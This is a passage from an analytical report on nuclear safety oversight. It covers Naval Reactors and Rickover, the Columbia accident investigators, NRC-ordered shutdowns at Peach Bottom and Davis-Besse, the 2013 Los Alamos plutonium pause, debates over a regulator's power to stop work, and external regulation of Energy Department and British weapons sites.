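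SL-1 supports Rickover's argument but doesn't prove it. The Army wanted a simple plant that it could transport and assemble in the Arctic, and a safer arrangement of control rods might have prevented the accident whoever was in charge. But someone would have had to insist on that arrangement, and to close the plant when its parts deteriorated. Rickover told Congress that he had often rejected proposals for smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors because they all sacrificed conservative engineering. The Army shut down its last reactor in the 1970s and is now trying to start again with its Janus program.

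### The *Columbia* investigators and NASA

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's organization had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They did not seek photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and the engineers studying the strike had little direct connection to the people making decisions. NASA's safety offices depended on funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

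The investigators held up three organizations as models: Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies Air Force rockets before launch. They admired Naval Reactors for its worst-case analysis, its written reasons for each technical requirement and its insistence on hearing minority opinions. Naval Reactors had also studied NASA's mistakes more carefully than NASA had, and since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*.

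The most important difference was who could grant waivers. A shuttle manager could weigh a safety requirement against cost and schedule, and waive it. In the Navy programs, managers had to get waivers from engineers who were not responsible for the schedule. The investigators wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", according to a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

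The Columbia investigators' account of Naval Reactors needs some qualification. Naval Reactors is independent of the managers who build the rest of the ship, but it also develops the reactors, buys them and asks Congress for the money. SUBSAFE fits the investigators' description better, because a separate organization verifies that the submarines meet its requirements. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, the investigators' executive secretary had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters for more than thirty years, and five members of their support team also came from the naval nuclear program. These ties help explain why the investigators knew the program so well, but they also mean that their praise was not an outside assessment.

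NASA engineers had already begun visiting Naval Reactors in January 2003, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003). After the accident, NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer but soon spread the work among its field centers.

A decision in June 2006 showed that this gave the engineers much less power than Naval Reactors has. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to recommend launching the shuttle *Discovery* because they worried that more foam could break off. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted his decision, and *Discovery* returned safely. Griffin may have judged the risk correctly, but he was free to reject the officials' advice. They did not design the shuttle, buy its parts or choose its crew, so they had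 no other way to stop the launch.

### Why the model might not travel

Rickover regulated nuclear power and was also a strong advocate of it. With help from Congress, he fought the Navy for years to get more nuclear ships. Yet he was skeptical of self-regulation by others. A heading in his 1970 testimony, listed by the Naval Reactors Historical Association, reads "Industry cannot police itself". He would have answered a charge of inconsistency by saying that a manufacturer has to make a profit and Naval Reactors does not, but a public official can also become attached to a program.

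The director's mistakes are particularly hard for others in the program to correct. Bowman told Congress that he listened to both sides of every technical dispute and that nobody needed to fear punishment for dissent. The foreword to Duncan's book, written by a submarine officer who had known Rickover since the 1940s, gives a harsher picture of Rickover's time. It calls him a "czar" who humiliated job applicants, drove out possible successors and ignored his own failing powers. Rickover stayed until he was 82, when a Navy secretary half his age forced him out. Most of the program's early record comes from this period, when dissent depended heavily on his temper. The eight-year term in Reagan's order makes it harder for a director to stay too long, though the two secretaries can still extend it.

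The technology may explain part of the success, because a regulator can set firm standards more easily after thousands of reactor-years with one kind of machine than when nobody knows how the machine will fail. Naval Reactors has concentrated on pressurized-water reactors since it started up the prototype for the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, in 1953. Its second submarine, the *Seawolf*, used a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but Rickover had it replaced with a water-cooled one. When a problem appears on one ship, the program can correct the procedures on the others. It has also usually built a full-size prototype on land before sending a new design to sea, whereas the Fermi reactor's builders had no such prototype.

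The Navy also has strong reasons of its own to want safe reactors. A submarine's crew lives close to the reactor and has no other power source that can do the same job. Rickover said he wanted a warship that could carry out its mission "and return". An accident would also make foreign governments less willing to admit nuclear ships, which now visit more than 150 ports. By contrast, a warhead can work perfectly even if the plant that made it endangered its workers. The shielding dispute shows that safety and performance conflicted in the Navy too, but the sailors who would have used the lighter submarine would also have received the radiation.

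The record since 1982 is good evidence that the program did not depend on Rickover's presence alone. His successors have run it for longer than he did, and most of the reactor-years in the 2003 total came after he left. But they inherited his staff, his methods and an organization that had been choosing and training its own people for three decades. A new program could quickly copy the executive order, but it would not have those people. Rickover told Congress about an admiral who had asked for a copy of one of Rickover's procedures, hoping it would fix the engines on his conventional ships, and said that it had not fixed them.

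### Outside review of the reactors

Congress has reinforced the program's exemption from licensing by barring any federal spending on NRC licensing of the Energy Department's defense facilities. The rule dates from 1980 and is now in the U.S. Code as *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025).

Some outside experts see the classified work. Rickover said in 1979 that the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards independently reviewed the safety of operating nuclear ships. In 2003, Bowman's safety analysts kept in touch with the NRC and promoted its best practices within the program. Reviewers from the NRC and the committee know commercial reactors well and do not depend on the Navy for their careers, so they can question assumptions that people who have spent 25 years in Naval Reactors might share.

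Naval Reactors can approve a reactor despite objections from the NRC's review, whereas a utility facing the same objections would not get a license. The public can't hold a hearing on a submarine's design or read most of the analysis behind it. Environmental agencies have more freedom to check the results. They inspect the program's laboratories under ordinary pollution laws and sample the water near its bases, but they do not decide whether a reactor is safe enough to go to sea.

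## What the power to stop work achieves and what it costs

Naval Reactors can keep a ship in port and the NRC can close a power plant, but the Safety Board can only advise the Secretary of Energy. The Board's defenders reply that a good argument made in public usually gets results, so binding power adds less than it seems to. The best test of that claim is the set of cases in which someone did stop nuclear work, but the absence of an accident afterward doesn't show that the shutdown was needed. Investigators can usually establish who knew about a hazard and what finally made the operator deal with it, but rarely whether anyone would otherwise have been hurt.

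### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 24, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regional office received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC gave the owner, Philadelphia Electric, 36 hours to shut down the only reactor then running there. The NRC's first findings, in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), were that control room staff had slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, especially overnight, and that managers knew or should have known. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that at least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that operators had also left the control room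 unattended.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the order to the loss of "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, though nothing in the plant had broken.

The NRC hadn't known about the sleeping, but it had known about the bad management behind it. In June 1986 its staff criticized Peach Bottom's sloppy work and its managers' defensive attitude, and that November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately to express concern. The NRC had also fined the company, in one case doubling a $100,000 penalty because of the company's history, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in 1979 to inspect its own plants, also raised concerns, but it has no power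 to close a plant. After an inspection in December 1984, INPO warned the company's top two executives that performance was declining. A year later it put Peach Bottom in its lowest category and called standards there "unacceptably low".

The tip came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired late in 1986 to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they had seen, without result, and then went to the NRC. According to the NRC, the company's quality assurance program had failed to identify and correct the behavior. One witness said that operators had thrown a company inspector out of the control room and laughed about it afterward.

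Even after the shutdown, the company's executives at first blamed the operators, an explanation that the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected at a public meeting in September 1987. On January 11, 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board that the fault lay with headquarters. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988), and resigned on February 3. According to a later NRC assessment, the company did not produce a comprehensive plan until that April, after "considerable prodding".

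The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989. By then the company had replaced managers at every level up to the chief executive, hiring about half of the new ones from outside, according to a memo filed with the paper by Stello. It had also stopped promoting people by seniority. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

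Peach Bottom is good evidence that expert criticism can fail when the operator may ignore it. INPO understood what was wrong more than two years before the order, and its diagnosis shaped the eventual repair. But while the reactor was running, the company could hear the criticism and carry on as before. INPO had some leverage, because the company's insurer required copies of its evaluations, but it was not enough. After the March 31 order, the company could earn nothing from the plant until it had satisfied the NRC.

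INPO's advice to nuclear plant owners seems to have worked better. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (E&E News) describes 1998 MIT research which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Owners had a commercial reason to listen, since a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. They also knew that the NRC could close their plants, so we can't tell from the research what INPO would have achieved by itself.

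Nobody knows whether the sleeping operators would have caused an accident. The NRC has also used its power inconsistently. When it learned in 2007 that security guards at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty, it treated them far more leniently than the operators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* found no apparent reason for the difference.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

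At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the NRC had the power to stop a reactor and strong grounds for concern, but it misjudged the danger. The problem was in the reactor vessel's head, an 80-ton steel lid about six inches thick, with tubes called nozzles passing through it. In 2001 the operators of a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks in its nozzles. If a crack ran around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

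That August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reconstructs what the NRC knew about Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. The plant's license forbade any such leak. In mid-September the NRC's staff judged that running the plant past December would fail to meet four of the agency's five safety principles, and on November 21 they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut it down.

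At the end of November, the staff asked FirstEnergy whether it could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary. The company proposed to shut down by February 16, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One official later called the measures "window dressing", and the NRC learned that the operator would also have other duties.

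The agency also relied on a risk estimate, which put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year, and the NRC calculated about 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks. GAO's consultants found that the estimate left out corrosion and did not account for its large uncertainty. Even with these omissions, the estimated risk exceeded the level that the NRC's guidance normally allowed.

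On March 7, 2002, workers inspecting the reactor found a hole the size of a pineapple in the head. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the cracks and eaten through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at that spot. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

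The NRC later estimated that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months after February 16. The low end of that range falls in mid-April, about two weeks after the shutdown date FirstEnergy had first wanted. The NRC's *NRC Issues Preliminary Risk Analysis of the Combined Safety Issues at Davis-Besse* (2004) put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at 6 in 1,000, and the agency's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) kept that figure. That is more than 100 times the original annual estimate, although it also includes the risk from faults in the emergency cooling system that the company found later.

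The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had accepted the later date largely to spare FirstEnergy expense, and had demanded absolute proof of danger before they would act. The commissioners were furious. Replying for all of them as chairman, Meserve (2003) wrote in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern in waiting until February, and that the cracks turned out to be as the staff had predicted. Because the staff had not known about the corrosion, he dismissed the criticism as "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He conceded that they should have documented their reasons sooner. GAO found no records that could settle how much FirstEnergy's expense had influenced the decision.

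Meserve was right that a reasonable decision can turn out badly, but the NRC had a lot of evidence that something was corroding. Workers had cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and rust had collected in the radiation monitors' filters. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-colored deposits on the head. The inspectors didn't understand what these signs meant, and the NRC inspected FirstEnergy less because it regarded the company as a good performer.

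The burden of proof made the problem worse, because it falls on the NRC's staff once a plant has its license. The staff believed that an order based on an illegal leak would need direct proof of the leak, which they could get only by closing the plant. GAO called this a "Catch-22". The draft order avoided it by citing a potentially hazardous condition instead, but the NRC had no guidance on how much evidence such an order required.

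The NRC issued no formal order, but the threat of one brought the shutdown forward by six weeks. However, the NRC had asked for the inspection because of cracks, and FirstEnergy found the cavity only while checking for them. A veto is little use against a hazard that its holder doesn't recognize, and at Davis-Besse better expertise would have helped more than more legal power. The repairs and replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $640 million over two years. An earlier shutdown would have avoided only part of that cost, because the corrosion had been going on for at least four years.

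### The Los Alamos plutonium facility, 2013

Of these cases, the 2013 stoppage at Los Alamos best supports the view that advice can work. On June 27 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused the main work in its plutonium building without waiting for a regulator's order. He was concerned about criticality safety, which means preventing an accidental chain reaction. Putting too much plutonium too close together can start one, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby.

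The Safety Board's staff had visited the building from May 21 to 23, and the Board's chairman sent their findings to the Secretary of Energy (Winokur, 2013). Most criticality limits were missing from the operating procedures, and workers usually did not follow written procedures. Of the laboratory's 513 operations with such material, 135 lacked a criticality safety evaluation. The contractor had decided it needed 17 analysts for this work, but after many left over 18 months, it had two full-time analysts, two part-time analysts and three part-time subcontractors.

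During the visit, the Board's staff noticed a container of nuclear material in part of a sealed workstation where the rules allowed none. The laboratory evacuated the room and later paused work there. At a meeting the next day, several workers and production managers argued that the container's placement wasn't really a violation. McMillan then extended the pause to the whole building because of wider concerns, according to a trade report republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work.

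The Board's formal letter is dated July 15, more than two weeks after the pause, but the laboratory had known about the findings for weeks. Davis and Verhaagen (2013), the Board's representatives at the site, noted in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 21, 2013* that the laboratory was already answering questions about them from the government's field office. Their report for the following week, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013*, attributed the pause to reviews of procedures and criticality safety and to other recent assessments. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) told the Board that the pause was a precaution and reflected concerns that the laboratory and federal officials shared.

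The Board probably contributed to the decision, but it wasn't the only critic. Laboratory staff identified nine of the 15 violations found in the first half of 2013, the field office five and the Board's staff one. In 2005 the NNSA had found that the laboratory's criticality program broke the Energy Department's rules. The contractor wrote an improvement plan in 2006 but never finished carrying it out. In 2007, after the Board's staff raised concerns, the contractor discovered that its own rules would have let workers store enough nuclear material in some rooms to start a chain reaction. In 2011 workers broke the safety rules while arranging eight plutonium rods for a photograph.

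Expertise and persuasion eventually stopped the work, which is more than they achieved at Peach Bottom. But this took eight years from the first clear finding, and in that time the laboratory lost most of the people who could have corrected the problems. Under the laboratory's own policy, if any essential element of the program was inadequate, the only safe course was to stop until someone had fixed it. Nobody outside the laboratory enforced that policy. A regulator with a veto might have closed the building in 2005, or might have accepted the 2006 plan and then failed to check it, much as the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's promises.

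The pause was expensive even without a regulator's order. *DOE Report Outlines Criticality Safety Shortfalls* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that in July 2014 work was restarting only slowly and the department still rated the criticality program "inadequate". Other operators have responded to the Board differently. The Secretary, for example, rejected its advice on the tritium buildings at Savannah River.

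### The case that a veto costs too much

All three stoppages interrupted work already under way. Critics of the NRC worry more about reactors on which work never begins. Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14300*, signed on May 23, points out that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Of those the NRC has authorized since, only two have entered commercial operation. He blames an agency that guards against "the most remote risks" without considering the harm its caution does to the economy and national security. The White House likewise criticizes an "overly risk-averse culture" in *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

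The argument is strong because a country that doesn't build a reactor still needs electricity. Trump notes that other energy sources also carry risks, including air pollution. If a regulator delays a safe reactor and a utility burns coal instead, people may die as a result, and nobody will hold the regulator responsible.

Trump also objects to how the NRC charges for its reviews. It bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review means higher fees as well as lost time. He argues that the agency's long timelines "maximize fees". The NRC does not make a profit, but Congress requires it to recover most of its budget from the industry, so it has had little financial reason to hurry.

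His order requires the NRC to write fixed deadlines into its rules. The NRC must decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on an application to keep running an old one. It must set shorter deadlines where it can, and may pause them only when the applicant is at fault. The order enforces the deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover, so a late review would cost the agency money instead of earning it.

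#### What else slowed construction

The count of reactors is weaker evidence than it looks. From 1975 the NRC regulated the industry through the last years of the boom as well as the slump that followed. Utilities had begun canceling orders before the Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive.

Trump's wording also implies that the NRC has authorized more reactors since 1978 than owners have put into service. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued combined licenses for 14 large reactors, and only two are running, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners of two others in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Construction of the other ten never began, largely because natural gas had become cheap and the first projects had gone badly.

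The licensing review for Vogtle took about four years, from 2008 to 2012. Construction took another twelve, until the second reactor entered service in 2024. The builders started before they had finished the detailed design, suppliers delivered faulty components, and the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation also contributed to the delays, because the NRC had required Westinghouse to strengthen the building around the reactor and had to approve many later design changes.

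Sometimes people outside the regulator prevent the use of a reactor that gets through licensing. In April 1989, the month it let Peach Bottom restart, the NRC was about to vote on a full-power license for the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island. NRC staff had judged the plant ready, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the owner was close to selling the $5.5 billion reactor to New York State for one dollar and permission to raise its rates, and the state planned to dismantle it.

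Recent reviews have also gone faster than the NRC's reputation suggests. On May 29, 2025, it approved NuScale's improved design for a small reactor, ahead of schedule and less than two years after accepting the application. Trump had signed his order only six days earlier, so the order can't explain the speed, but NuScale had already taken an earlier version through a much longer review. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 first scheduled, though they had sped up that review after the order. It isn't clear whether the reviewers finished early by asking fewer questions or just by wasting less time.

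This evidence suggests that licensing is a smaller cause of the drought than Trump suggests, but it doesn't rule out that the NRC contributed. A company that expects years of hourly bills may never apply. Both sides of this argument rest partly on events that nobody can count, because there is no record of the projects that were never proposed or the accidents that never happened.

### Weighing the two errors

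A safety body can err by letting dangerous work continue or by stopping safe work. If it demands more proof of safety, it will make the first mistake less often and the second more often. How much proof it should demand depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Suppose a regulator is considering a temporary shutdown that would remove a hazard. Let *C* be the cost of the lost time, *H* the harm from the worst accident, and *p* the chance of that accident if work continues. Stopping costs *C* whether or not the danger was real. Continuing has an expected harm of *p* × *H*. The regulator should stop the work when *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

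Davis-Besse provides a realistic value for *C*. GAO reports that FirstEnergy spent $23 million on replacement power during a routine 42-day shutdown in 2000. At that rate, replacement power for the seven weeks between the NRC's deadline and the actual shutdown would have cost about $27 million. The accident costs in this table are round numbers for illustration.

| Cost of the worst accident | Stop the reactor if the risk over seven weeks is greater than |
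|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 370 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 3,700 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 37,000 |

In 2001 the NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 1 in 200,000, which would justify waiting in every row. Its later estimate of 6 in 1,000 for a whole year comes to about 1 in 1,200 for seven weeks, if the risk was spread evenly. That would justify an immediate shutdown in the second and third rows but not the first. The chance of a very costly accident was lower than either figure, because the strong building around the reactor might have contained the radioactivity. The right decision therefore depended both on the size of the worst accident and on a risk estimate that was wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

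The value of time matters just as much. If those seven weeks had fallen during a severe power shortage and cost $270 million, every threshold in the table would be ten times higher. Trump's argument about pollution and national security amounts to saying that the NRC has used too low a value for *C*. That is open to reasonable debate, and the right value may differ between a routine repair and a new industry.

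When the possible harm is very large, a regulator that gets the balance right will still look overcautious. In the $100 billion row, it should be willing to stop a reactor that has a 1 in 3,700 chance of disaster. If it did this 3,700 times, it would prevent one accident on average, and the other 3,699 shutdowns would appear wasted. All the shutdowns together would cost about as much as the accident. So a long list of apparently needless shutdowns doesn't prove that the regulator's standard is too strict. A critic would have to show that it had overestimated the risk or the harm, or undervalued the time lost.

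Deadlines limit the cost of delay, but they don't produce evidence about safety. If an important question is still open at the 18-month deadline, the NRC has to either approve the reactor with the doubt unresolved or refuse an application that one more test might have rescued. Trump's order does not require approval, but it does require that a "reasonably diligent applicant" be able to get through successfully in the time allowed, which makes refusal harder to defend.

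The calculation also helps explain why an owner and a regulator can disagree even when they agree on the risk. The owner pays for the lost time, but neighbors and taxpayers would bear much of the cost of a severe accident. An owner that counted only the loss of its plant, perhaps $3 billion, would keep the reactor running until the risk of a severe accident over the seven weeks reached about 1 in 110. Expert advice could correct the owner's estimate of the risk, but the owner would still have less to lose than the public.

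## Can an outsider regulate secret government work?

When regulation causes a delay, the owner of a power reactor can complain about the cost, but the Energy Department can argue that a delay at a weapons plant endangers the country. Defenders of self-regulation also argue that the work is too secret to show to outsiders and too specialized for them to judge. For a few years in the 1990s, the department's own leaders rejected these arguments and tried to give up regulating the safety of its facilities.

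### The advisory committee of 1995

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that she wanted the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most American workplaces, to regulate worker safety at her department's sites. The next year, four House members introduced a bill that would have required an NRC license for every new nuclear weapons or research facility the department built. John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, told Congress that the NRC should regulate the weapons plants. John Conway, the Safety Board's chairman, opposed the idea, and the department asked for time to study it. The bill never left committee, but in January 1995 O'Leary appointed a 25-member advisory committee on the question, with Ahearne as co-chairman.

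In its report that December, the committee concluded that outsiders should regulate "essentially all aspects of safety" at the department's nuclear sites, in the words of Grumbly (1996), the official who had to carry out the advice. Either the NRC or a strengthened Safety Board would regulate the nuclear buildings. OSHA would protect most workers, and the states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would continue to enforce environmental law.

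The committee wanted the department to follow the same rules as industry and other federal agencies. It called the contamination at the department's sites and the huge cost of cleaning them up "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". It also found that officials had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny, according to GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998). Two months earlier, a presidential committee had reported that Cold War researchers secretly experimented on people and released radiation into the environment. It warned that similar secret releases could happen again and recommended that the EPA do more to oversee classified research, according to GAO's *Health and Safety* (1996).

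Ahearne's committee accepted that some work was too specialized for an outside regulator. It would have left the department in charge of security, at least at first, and of nuclear explosive safety, which includes preventing a warhead from detonating by accident. But it thought outsiders could judge the safety of the buildings where people handled plutonium.

O'Leary agreed, and in December 1996 she approved a plan to transfer all the department's nuclear facilities to the NRC over about ten years. Most of the civilian laboratories and reactors would move first, followed by the cleanup sites and finally the weapons plants. The Safety Board would oversee the weapons plants until the end, when its remaining staff would join the NRC. The department promised to send Congress a bill but never did.

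### The Safety Board's objections

The Safety Board was one of the firmest opponents of O'Leary's plan, which would have eliminated the Board. It made its fullest case in *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998), a report Congress requested.

The Board's main objection to NRC regulation was that it would cause delay. Opponents of a project can use NRC hearings and court appeals to slow it down, and the Board cited a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana whose application had failed after several years of hearings. The Board expected opponents of nuclear weapons to use the same procedures to cripple the weapons program. In a 1997 lawsuit, government lawyers had argued that even a brief disruption of the program could make other countries doubt the American deterrent.

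The Board also warned that the NRC could "overrule the President and Congress on an issue of national security" by refusing a license. Fines would be of little use, because the department would pay them with money Congress had provided for its work, including safety.

Conway, Eggenberger and colleagues (1996), in *FY 1997 Defense Authorization Hearing*, attacked the advisory committee's proposal to let states set stricter safety standards that did not "unduly hinder" the department, and predicted years of litigation over the word "unduly".

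Joseph DiNunno, a Board member who had served on Ahearne's committee, took a more moderate position. In *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno* (1995), he agreed that in principle the department no longer had any reason to regulate itself, except in some weapons work. But he doubted that a regulator would make the plants much safer than a good internal program with the Board watching it. He also wanted proof that the benefits would justify the cost. If Congress did want a regulator, he preferred to enlarge the Board, which already knew the most hazardous plants.

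Cost was a serious concern. The NRC estimated that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more employees and $150 million to $200 million a year to regulate the whole department, while the Safety Board was spending less than $15 million a year. The department estimated its own costs at $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion over more than a decade. The $3.9 billion estimate assumed that several buildings could share a license and that contractors would become much more productive.

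Almost none of these objections concern secrecy itself. The Board could not easily object to outsiders seeing secrets, because its own cleared staff read classified documents at the weapons plants. DiNunno noted that security might limit public hearings, but Congress could design a licensing process that kept classified evidence out of public hearings. Congress could also let the president override a license refusal in an emergency, which would answer the complaint that regulators might overrule him. The argument about delay is harder to answer, because any real power to stop work can delay it.

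Congress had already given the Board a similar power once. Conway and his colleagues mention that Congress required the Board to certify that Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that had made plutonium pits, was ready before operations there could resume. The plant never made pits again, largely because the Cold War ended, so nobody learned how such a veto would work on a busy production line.

The Board also argued that persuasion was enough. By November 1998 it had issued 174 specific recommendations, and no Secretary had rejected one. That argument is weaker today, after the rejection of the Board's advice on Savannah River and the refusals of access in 2026.

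### The NRC's trial reviews

O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, wanted to test outside regulation before asking Congress for a law. On November 21, 1997, he and the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, agreed that the NRC would simulate regulation at six to ten sites over two years. NRC staff would review each site as if it were applying for a license, but would have no power over it.

They completed three reviews, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge and a storage basin for used fuel at Savannah River. GAO pointed out that none of the three had a reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, although problems at such places had prompted the push for outside regulation. The department's defense and cleanup programs funded 80 percent of its 3,500 nuclear facilities.

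Dicus (1999), Jackson's successor as NRC chairman, presented the NRC's conclusions to Congress in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*. The reviewers found no significant obstacle to regulating similar civilian sites and expected few changes to buildings or procedures. The NRC thought it could license the Berkeley and Oak Ridge sites immediately. It estimated that regulating Berkeley would take about a fifth of one employee's time.

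The department expected much higher costs, but GAO examined the figures and found that they "appear inflated" (Jones, 1999, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*).

| Possible cost of moving to NRC regulation | Department's estimate | What the NRC or GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transition at Berkeley | $170,000 | The NRC could license the site at once |
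| Dismantling two disused accelerators at Berkeley | $75 million | The figure came from a 1992 report; the laboratory had always planned the work and now expected to pay about half as much |
| Radiation alarms at Oak Ridge | About $4 million | The NRC would probably not require them |
| Transition at the Savannah River basin | $5.3 million to $12.8 million | The basin needed some changes but had no urgent safety problem |

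Much of the disagreement was about whether the Department of Energy would give up its own inspections. At a public meeting in March 1999, NRC Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that adding NRC oversight to the department's existing system would produce "the worst of all worlds" (NRC, *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, 1999). He wanted to license the University of California, which ran the Berkeley laboratory, and treat it like any other large university with radioactive material.

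By then Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, had ended the experiment. He told Congress on February 19, 1999, that the reviews had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits and that the costs and difficulties seemed greater. He thought the money would do more good elsewhere in the department. McGaffigan complained that the Berkeley report had been ready for most of a year while the department refused to agree on its wording. Carl Paperiello, who led the NRC's work, said the department's attitude had changed as its managers changed.

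The evidence favored the NRC on civilian laboratories, but even there it struggled to show that regulation would prevent accidents. The sites it visited seemed to operate safely. When Jackson asked what the NRC would add, Paperiello mentioned a clear process, openness and public confidence. OSHA had more concrete evidence from its own simulated inspections. It found 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious, and two needed immediate correction.

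Dicus warned her fellow commissioners not to generalize from the three sites. She thought many of the department's other facilities were less safe than the NRC would like and would be very costly to regulate. Her warning supports arguments both for and against outside regulation, because the plants that would cost the most to bring up to standard are also the ones where a regulator might do the most good.

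The NRC had asked to put off Congress's questions about defense sites until the reviews were finished, but Richardson ended the reviews early, so they could not settle the argument about weapons plants. GAO's July 2002 testimony, *Department of Energy*, found that the next administration held essentially the same position as Richardson.

### Britain's licensed weapons sites

While Peña was planning his experiment, Britain put its main weapons sites under its civilian nuclear regulator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains British warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. A defense minister, Lord Gilbert, announced that AWE's contractor would need a license from July 1, 1997, which placed the sites in "the same regulatory regime as civil nuclear sites" (Hansard, 1997). The Ministry of Defence took full ownership of the current license holder, AWE plc, in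 2021, but the company still needs the license.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which later took over the civilian regulator's work, can stop AWE at several points. One license condition requires AWE to classify changes to existing plants by their effect on safety and to get ONR's formal agreement for important ones. AWE sought this agreement for a new safety case at its Uranium Technology Centre, which supports the weapons program, after a review found safety shortfalls there (ONR, 2021). AWE's plan for a new safety justification covering all of Aldermaston had a "hold point", a stage it could not pass without ONR's consent (ONR, 2022). The standard British license also lets the regulator order a plant to shut down and stay shut until the regulator agrees to a restart.

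ONR's powers even cover some work on warhead explosives. In October 2024, ONR served an enforcement notice after workers at Aldermaston damaged an explosive component while assembling it for a test (UK Defence Journal, *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*). The incident posed no radiation risk, but AWE had to improve how it planned and supervised such work.

Inspectors can see this work because they pass government security vetting and receive the secret information their duties require. ONR publishes accounts of many of its decisions without the classified details. The reports on the two safety cases are marked "OFFICIAL", the lowest British classification. The public can learn that AWE needed permission and why ONR gave it, but can't check the whole analysis.

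The Ministry of Defence keeps the most specialized work under its own Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. A table in that regulator's agreement with the civil regulator (ONR) puts both AWE sites under both regulators, but leaves the design of weapons and naval reactors to the defense regulator. Ahearne's committee made a similar exception for nuclear explosive safety.

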